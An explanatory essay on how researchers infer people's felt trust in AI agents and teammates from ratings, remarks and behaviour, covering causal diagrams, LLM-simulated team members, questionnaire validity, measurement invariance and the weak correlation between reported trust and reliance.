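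Such a diagram can suggest causes worth testing, but it shows real causes only if certain assumptions hold, including that the data cover every important common cause. Suppose finishing a mission quickly leads a team to write cheerful messages and rate the AI highly. If the data do not include the mission's progress, the software may draw an arrow from joy to trust, even though making the messages more cheerful would not have increased trust.

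An arrow can also point the wrong way, because different diagrams may fit the same observations equally well. For example, suggestions might lower trust in the AI, but people probably also make more suggestions when the AI's plan isn't working. Nguyen and colleagues warn about confounding, yet they advise leaders to cultivate a positive emotional climate so that teams will trust AI more. To support that advice, researchers would have to change the emotional tone of randomly chosen teams and compare their trust in AI with that of the other teams.

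The scores may also not measure what their names suggest. If a mission involves rescuing injured people, teammates will use words such as "hurt" to describe the work, and a word list could count those words as moral concern about harm. A team would then score higher on moral concern just because it found more victims.

Causes matter less to someone who only wants to estimate trust. Joyful messages could be a useful sign of trust even if success produced both the joy and the trust. But they would stop being a useful sign when success and trust didn't occur together, for instance in a team that won despite its AI.

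### Simulated teammates

Nguyen and colleagues hope to study trust with "human digital twins", which in their work are language models that play the human members of a team. Researchers don't have to recruit or pay these models, and can run many scenarios with them. The models' words would be useful evidence about human trust only if they resembled what people say, so the researchers first tested whether they did.

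They used five language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B. Each received three versions of a prompt. The basic version described the mission and each team member's role. The next added chat logs from a real mission in which the players had done better than average. The fullest version also gave the mission's outcome and presented the logs as an example to follow. The researchers ran every combination of model and prompt 20 times for 100 turns each, for a total of 300 conversations and 30,000 turns.

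All five models produced more positive talk than the real team did. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the human level when its prompt included the additional context. The other four used much more subjective language than the real players. Llama was the most likely to misunderstand the task, and once tried to write the entire simulation in a single reply.

The comparison with people was narrow despite the number of turns, because the human baseline came from a single mission. It can't show how much real teams differ from each other. The same mission also supplied the example logs in the longer prompts, so a model could score better by imitating those logs without getting better at predicting how another team would talk.

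Excessive cheerfulness in simulated teams is a particular problem for research on trust because, in the real messages, sadness went with lower trust in the AI's recommendations. A simulated team that rarely sounds unhappy might keep praising an AI that a human team would have given up on. Nguyen and colleagues also found disruptive personalities difficult to represent, and they note that commercial models' safety measures make this harder.

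The researchers expect some experiments to work poorly when language models stand in for people, whatever the prompt. People react to a breach of integrity partly with emotion, and the researchers doubt that a language model would lose as much trust, or for as long. They think competence and transparency are better subjects for simulation. They planned a study that would vary the AI agent's competence and transparency, along with the simulated humans' openness, agreeableness and propensity to trust AI.

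The simulation tested only whether the models talked like a human team, and did not measure trust. Its findings about tone may no longer apply, because it used small models from 2024 that are far behind those of late 2026. A test with current models should compare them with several human missions left out of the prompts, including some in which the AI gave bad advice and the players said so.

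## When can an expression of trust be read as felt trust?

On Monday Hanna rates her trust in the coding agent at 4 out of 5. On Tuesday she merges one of its changes without reading it, and on Wednesday she tells Joel that she would never leave it alone with the refunds. Anyone who wants to know what she feels about the agent has to work backwards from these signs, which takes several assumptions:

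1. Hanna has a definite attitude towards the agent.
2. She can tell by introspection what that attitude is.
3. She reports it candidly.
4. She understands the words of a scale as other people do.
5. The scale measures the same thing for an AI as for a human.
6. The sign rises when trust rises.
7. The other causes of the sign stay constant.
8. The sign dates from the time when she held the attitude.

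Introspection, candour and wording matter mainly for questionnaires. The other assumptions apply to actions and remarks as well.

### One equation, two unknowns

Statisticians call felt trust a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from things they can observe. A simple model of the inference is:

E = a + bT + cZ + error

E is the expression, such as a rating or the share of changes that Hanna merges without reading. T is her felt trust, and Z is everything else that affects E, such as workload, a manager's orders or a wish to please. The constant a is the value of E when T and Z are both zero. The weights b and c measure how strongly T and Z affect E, and the error is random variation, such as a slip of the mouse.

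Suppose that a is 0, b and c are both 1, and there is no error:

| | Felt trust (T) | Other causes (Z) | Expression (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Joel | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Joel trusts the agent more than Hanna does, but Hanna has more work to get through, so they merge the same share of changes unread. An observer who sees only their totals, both 5, cannot tell who trusts the agent more. Watching them for another month would reduce any random error, but both totals would still be 5.

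A second sign helps if the other causes affect it differently. If workload doesn't affect a private rating, for example, the ratings are 2 and 3, and the observer can work out the workload by subtraction. But the observer then has to make the further assumption that workload doesn't affect the rating.

### Having an attitude and reporting it

People can answer a question about trust without having an attitude to report. On the agent's first day Hanna has no view of it, but she will still give it a number if the form has five boxes and no "don't know" option. Later her trust may vary by task. If she would give the agent 5 for help pages and 1 for refunds, an overall rating of 3 doesn't describe her trust in it for either task.

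A researcher can check whether a participant's stated trust reflects a settled attitude by asking her the same question again after a week in which she has not used the agent. If her answers differ widely, either she has no settled attitude or the question is a bad one. Stable answers are better evidence of a settled attitude, although she may only remember which box she ticked.

The second assumption, that people can judge their own trust through introspection, is harder to test. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people may struggle to do this accurately. For example, if Hanna relaxes only out of habit when the tests pass, she may not know it. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, covers only trust as people consciously think of it, because that is the part they can report.

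Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements could reveal trust that people are unaware of. The US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, decided against using bodily measures in their experiment because the suitable ones all tracked arousal, which they considered closer to stress than to trust. So researchers who doubt what someone reports about their own trust have no better measure to check it against.

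People can misreport their trust to make a good impression. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this tendency, called social desirability, among the limits of self-reports. Joel recommended buying the agent, so he may rate it generously if his manager will see the form.

People may also understate their trust. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They reported high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The paper's explanation is that trust follows judgements of knowledge, while reliance also depends on social factors that make experts harder to approach. That is plausible, since asking a chatbot a basic question is less embarrassing than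 asking an expert. But students might also have expressed scepticism about AI because they thought an education researcher wanted to hear it, and interviews can't show which explanation is right.

An experimenter could randomly tell some employees that their trust ratings are anonymous and others that their manager will see them. A difference between the groups' ratings would show that some people changed their answers based on who would see them. If there were no difference, both groups might have been candid, or the first group might not have believed the promise of anonymity.

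### The questionnaires in use

Razin and Feigh looked for experiments up to June 2021 that measured trust in machines by self-report. They found 173 experiments and 62 different questionnaires. The shares below overlap because researchers often combined parts of several questionnaires.

| What researchers used | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| A single question | 12.6% |
| Two questions | 12.0% |
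| A questionnaire of their own | 33.7% |
| One of the 12 most popular questionnaires | 47.9% |
| Another existing questionnaire | 26.9% |

Nearly a quarter of the questionnaires had no analysis of reliability or validity, and about as many had only Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. Three rewordings of "I trust the agent" would get a very high alpha but tell us little more than one of them. Razin and Feigh want alpha to be above 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95, or even 0.9, because higher values suggest that the questions repeat each other. Alpha also rises as a questionnaire gets longer, and it can't show what the questions measure, since people might answer a dozen questions about liking the agent just as consistently.

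Researchers who write their own questionnaires often borrow questions, or whole groups of questions, from older ones. Nguyen and colleagues object that heavily altered versions no longer measure trust as the original defined it. Suppose a researcher drops a statement about deception because it sounds odd for a coding agent, and changes "dependable" to "writes dependable code". The new version is mostly about ability, but the researcher may keep the old name and cite the old validation study.

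Razin and Feigh are more optimistic than these figures might suggest. They compared the better-validated questionnaires and concluded that these converge on ten factors despite using different vocabulary. This helps anyone choosing a scale, but it doesn't show that people's answers match their feelings, because every questionnaire in the comparison relies on people to recognise their feelings and report them honestly.

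The most popular trust questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. About a fifth of the experiments in Razin and Feigh's sample used it. Researchers commonly reverse the scores for negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive", and combine all 12 answers into one trust score. Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single score makes sense for AI. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate what they saw. The answers suggested two factors, trust and distrust, and did not fit a single factor.

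If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, a single score can't distinguish someone with no strong feelings about the agent from someone who finds it both impressive and sinister, because both would score near the middle. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring trust and distrust separately.

However, the two factors could be partly an effect of wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and some people respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Razin and Feigh advise caution about any factors that only separate positive questions from negative ones. To show that distrust is a separate attitude, researchers would need to find something that changes distrust without changing trust, or a behaviour that distrust predicts better than trust does.

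McGrath and colleagues tested the old scale on current AI applications and also produced a three-question version. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system, so b in the model is not zero. But a stated intention is also a self-report, so this does not show that the score predicts what people do.

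Trust surveys for teams that include an autonomous agent may need different questions. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys written to measure trust in people or automation may miss what is specific to these teams. A questionnaire is sensitive if its score changes when trust changes. Suppose Hanna comes to trust the agent to speak up early when Joel's instructions contradict each other. If a questionnaire asks only about accuracy and dependability, her score stays the same even though her trust has changed.

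### Reading the scale alike

Altered questionnaires often rely on the assumption that respondents share a definition of trust, which Nguyen and colleagues call problematic. Tielman and colleagues found at their workshops that even specialists don't share one. Hanna may tick 4 to mean that she reads only the large changes, while Joel ticks 4 to mean that he reads nothing. In the model, their values of a or b differ, so the same number stands for different amounts of trust.

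One check is to have Hanna and Joel rate the same invented agent from a short description. If Hanna gives it 3 and Joel gives it 4, part of the difference between their other ratings probably comes from how they use the scale. This works only if they picture the agent the same way.

The same problem arises when one person rates both a human and an AI. "Has integrity" may bring to mind honesty in Joel's case and uncorrupted data in the agent's. Suppose that Hanna trusts both at exactly 3, but courtesy adds half a point whenever she rates a person:

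Rating of Joel = 0.5 + 3 = 3.5

Rating of the agent = 0 + 3 = 3.0

From her ratings, a researcher would report that people trust AI less, even though she trusts both equally. This false half-point gap is larger than any gap Georganta and Ulfert found between human and "AI" teammates. That does not mean courtesy explains their results, but comparing averages depends on the assumption that the scale works the same way for both kinds of teammate.

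Statisticians call this assumption measurement invariance and can test part of it. They fit the same factor model to ratings of humans and ratings of AI, then check whether the loadings (which play the role of b) and the intercepts (which play the role of a) are equal. If only the loadings match, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things in the two cases, but not average trust. The test can't detect courtesy that raises every answer about a person by the same amount, so that courtesy will look like extra trust.

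### Signs that move for other reasons

A sign of trust may not increase with trust, even when nothing else affects it. In the 1995 model, Hanna merges a change without reading it if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. If the risk is 3, she merges without reading whether her trust is 4 or 5, and reads first whether it is 1 or 2. Her action shows whether her trust exceeds the risk, but little about how far above or below it her trust is. To find that out, a researcher would have to watch her handle changes of varying risk and find the level of risk at which she starts to read.

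In real work, the other causes of an expression of trust are rarely constant. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for four of the tasks. The aviators reported their general propensity to trust technology beforehand and their trust in the automation after each of four trials. Those with a higher propensity reported more trust in the automation, but neither measure predicted how much they used it.

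Mental workload and the type of task did predict use of the automation. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. Without a prompt, they handed over fast-changing tasks, such as tracking a target, more often than other tasks. Ranes and colleagues call the result a "belief-behavior gap". With only 17 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so the finding is stronger evidence that workload and the type of task matter than that trust doesn't matter.

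People's use of automation also depends on their self-confidence, which questionnaires about the machine leave out. In the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. If Hanna and a new trainee both rate their trust in the agent at 4, but Hanna rates her confidence in her own code at 5 and the trainee rates theirs at 2, we should expect the trainee to hand over much more work to the agent.

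Combining groups that differ can reverse the apparent relationship between what people report and what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying on the AI more also agreed with its advice more often across the experiment (a correlation of 0.43). But the correlations within three conditions that showed people different explanations, or none, were all negative (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, the last not significant). This can happen if some conditions raise both reported reliance and agreement, which creates a positive correlation overall even though the correlation within each condition is negative. A researcher who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the reports were a fair guide to people's behaviour, which would be wrong within any one condition.

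### Measuring at the right moment

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake on Wednesday. Hanna merged 9 of its 10 changes unread on Monday and Tuesday, but only 1 of 10 on Thursday and Friday. On Friday afternoon she rates her trust at 1 out of 5. That rating fits her behaviour on Friday, but it looks far too low compared with her average for the week, which is 50 per cent of changes merged unread.

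Many experiments collect only one trust rating, at the end. Earlier studies had found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether the trust people reported just after one decision predicted switching to the AI's answer in the next. Hartzler and colleagues asked people to report their trust in real time and found that behaviours indicating high trust were more common when people reported high trust.

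Nguyen and colleagues point out that people tire of repeated trust surveys and anchor on their earlier answers. Recording behaviour can also affect the trust people report. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants answered before seeing what the machine advised, so that the researchers could tell whether the advice changed their answers. Reported trust did not follow the machine's reliability, although it had in an earlier study. The researchers suspect that committing to an answer first may have altered how people saw the advice.

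### How closely reports and behaviour agree

Human factors researchers often use "dependence" to cover both reliance and compliance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found it "quite low" on average. People who trust automation more therefore do not necessarily depend on it more.

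Patton's dissertation reviews the same question and gives an average correlation of 0.15 (0.13 in its discussion) between reported trust and dependence, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in dependence. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

This average is a rough estimate. Of the 25 correlations in Patton's table, eight are negative, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people. Several of the correlations come from the same participants. Patton had to leave out many papers that did not report the necessary statistics, and one included paper reported its significant correlation but not its non-significant one. If such selective reporting is common, the true average is even lower.

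Patton suggests that monitoring may be a better behavioural sign of trust, because people who trusted the automation more looked at it less (an average correlation of −0.31). The average weakens to −0.14 if it includes a study in which people had to click to see more information. The −0.31 figure comes from only three correlations in two studies, one with six participants, so it is too early to prefer monitoring on this evidence.

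Experiments with newer systems also disagree. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in how much weight they gave an AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were better at switching to its correct advice and worse at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1 and 21 per cent of the variation in these two measures, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. The larger figures are probably correlations (0.24 and 0.21) mislabelled as percentages of variation.

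*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguished several kinds of trust in a conversational AI. After controlling for people's initial position, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether they relied on it (standardised coefficient of 0.21). People may also have trusted the AI in other ways that did not affect this decision. A low correlation between "trust" and a behaviour can therefore mean that the questionnaire measured a kind of trust that is irrelevant to that behaviour.

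In contrast, *Transparent systems, opaque results* found strong correlations between rated trust and compliance with an automated aid, 0.59 in one condition and 0.67 in the other. Participants had good reason to follow the aid, since those who complied more manoeuvred more safely. With only 42 participants, the exact values are uncertain, but they suggest that ratings and behaviour can go together. The background to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes other research in which ratings and behaviour sometimes matched and sometimes did not. One team used the term "trust reliance paradox" for the difference between what people reported and what they did with a chatbot.

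When experiments change a machine's reliability, trust ratings sometimes respond more than dependence does and sometimes less. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence*, dependence rose and fell with reliability while rated trust stayed the same.

Most of these correlations compare different people, which is a poor test of whether one person's behaviour follows that person's trust. Consider how often Hanna and Joel merge the agent's changes unread:

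| | Trust in March | Merged unread in March | Trust in April | Merged unread in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 4 | 10% | 5 | 20% |
| Joel | 2 | 40% | 3 | 50% |

Hanna and Joel each merge more of the agent's work without reading it when their own trust rises. But in both months Hanna trusts the agent more than Joel does and still merges less unread, because she is a cautious reviewer whatever she thinks of the agent. In the model, this means her a is lower than his. A manager who wants to notice that Hanna's trust is falling should therefore compare what she merges unread now with what she merged unread a month ago, rather than with what Joel merges.

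### What measurement error can explain

Part of the gap between reports and behaviour comes from random error. In statistics, the reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error, so a measure with a reliability of 1 has none. (This has nothing to do with how reliable the AI is.) Random error makes two measures look less related than the things they measure, an effect called attenuation:

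Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that felt trust and the tendency to depend on an AI really correlate at 0.6. A good questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but the behaviour comes from a handful of decisions and has a reliability of only 0.4:

0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The true relationship accounts for 36 per cent of the variation, but the observed one for only 13 per cent. Recording four times as many decisions of the same kind would raise the reliability of the behavioural measure to about 0.73 and the observed correlation to about 0.49.

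Measurement error alone is unlikely to turn a true correlation of 0.6 into Patton's average of 0.15. With a questionnaire as reliable as the one in the example, the reliability of the behaviour measure would have to be about 0.07, which is almost pure noise. Behaviour averaged over many decisions is rarely that erratic. In the building searches that Gurney and colleagues analysed, even people's first choice helped to predict what they did later.

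With the more plausible reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.25, so trust would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in dependence instead of 2. Error makes the gap look bigger than it is, but on these assumptions most of the gap is real. In a study with very few decisions, error could explain much more of it. Readers can't tell unless the researchers publish the reliability of their behavioural measure, which they seldom do, although they routinely report alpha for the questionnaire.

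The correlation between trust and behaviour also depends on how much trust varies among the people studied. Everyone in an experiment usually works with the same AI, so their trust varies less than it would across the many systems people meet at work. Suppose that trust and all other causes contribute equally and independently to the variation in behaviour, and that trust and behaviour are measured without error. The correlation between them is then 0.71. If the variance in trust falls to a quarter, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though trust affects each person's behaviour exactly as before.

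The attenuation formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a passing mood makes Hanna both tick a higher number and skip a review, the shared error raises the correlation. The formula does not correct for a manager's order to merge by five o'clock, which is a systematic cause and so belongs in Z. Collecting more data under the same manager will not average out its effect.

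### When words and deeds disagree

Suppose that Hanna rates her trust in the agent at 5 out of 5 and still reads every line it writes. One of these two measures may be faulty. She may have ticked 5 to please Joel, or the log may count a file as read when she only opened it. If so, better measures should agree more closely, as they may have done with closer timing for Hartzler and colleagues. But a researcher could explain away any awkward result this way, so the researcher should have independent evidence of the fault, such as a rating that drops when Hanna answers anonymously.

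People who favour this interpretation also have to decide which measure to doubt. Nguyen and colleagues cite the argument that trust in automation is indisputable only when someone relies on it. Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone are not enough to predict how aviators will use automation. But a questionnaire can measure trust well and still fail to predict use, because use also depends on other things.

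On a second interpretation, both measures are right, because one measures an attitude and the other a behaviour. Hanna trusts the agent completely, but she reads every line because company policy requires it. Lee and See took this view in 2004 when they wrote that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. Raees and Papangelis add that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it, so we shouldn't expect the two to match on any particular occasion.

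It can be sensible to rely on an AI without thinking highly of it. The National Academies committee gives the example of an AI that does a task worse than a person would but frees the person for something more important. Trust may also matter when it does not change use, in ways that usage figures alone would not show. Patton argues that operators who have to depend on automation they don't trust may feel more stress and keep checking it, and their other work may suffer.

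This interpretation predicts that the gap will remain even with perfect measurement but shrink when researchers hold the other causes constant. The evidence fits this fairly well. Workload changes compliance without any sign that people trust the machine more, and a more reliable machine tends to raise both trust and dependence, at different rates. But the interpretation doesn't justify saying that people trust a machine however they behave. If Hanna had a free choice, no policy to follow and nothing else to gain from reading, and she still read every line for a year, we would be right to doubt her rating of 5.

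A third interpretation questions whether trust is a single hidden quantity. Chiou and Lee, whose model the National Academies committee adopted, say that trust develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an automated agent. One factor they consider important is responsivity, the degree to which the agent adapts to the person and the situation. For example, after Hanna complains that six hundred lines are too many, the agent starts sending changes of fifty. She reads them faster, and the agent learns which ones she wants explained. Her rating and her reading each reflect one moment in this sequence, so on this interpretation neither is the single measure of her trust.

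The committee recommends looking for cooperation, especially in "strain tests", where one teammate helps another to its own disadvantage. For example, the agent might give up its place in the queue for the test servers so that Hanna can fix an urgent fault, and she might later spend an hour correcting its instructions when doing the work herself would have been quicker. These exchanges show cooperation that can't be measured by counting accepted changes.

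The strongest form of this interpretation goes too far. It holds that trust exists only in the interaction, so the question of what Hanna really feels has no answer. But she could leave the company and still distrust the agent a year later, when the two no longer interact. The committee itself opens its chapter with Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. In a milder form of the interpretation, the attitude is real but every exchange changes it. This fits the equation if today's behaviour can affect tomorrow's T, as it does through outcomes in the 1995 model. Researchers then need a series of measurements, because they can learn very little from a single pair of scores.

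### People whose feelings nobody knows

Language models that play human team members produce ratings and remarks about trust, but it is unknown whether these reflect any feeling. A researcher has the expressed trust and the prompt, but no measure of felt trust. Adding "you trust the agent at 2 out of 7" to the prompt does not provide one, because the model's answers then show how well it follows that instruction.

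That is still good enough for some jobs. If a researcher instructs half of the simulated engineers to distrust the agent, the researcher can check whether software for scoring messages tells the two halves apart. Simulated respondents can also show that a reworded question is ambiguous before any person answers it. Testing a statistical method doesn't require a language model. The researcher can use the equation to generate a thousand invented people with known values of T and Z, then check whether the method recovers those values.

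Simulated people cannot test the assumptions about real people. Nguyen and colleagues expect them to answer repeated questionnaires more consistently than humans do. Their answers would therefore not show the fatigue and anchoring that a researcher needs to know about. It is also unclear how to reproduce the different ways people understand the same question. Experiments that vary a robot's body or human likeness also lose validity with simulated people, because they depend on what people see, hear and feel in the robot's presence.

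Even if a future model correctly predicted every rating Joel gave, including the generous 5 on the form that his manager would read, we would be no better able to tell whether he gave the 5 out of trust or tact.
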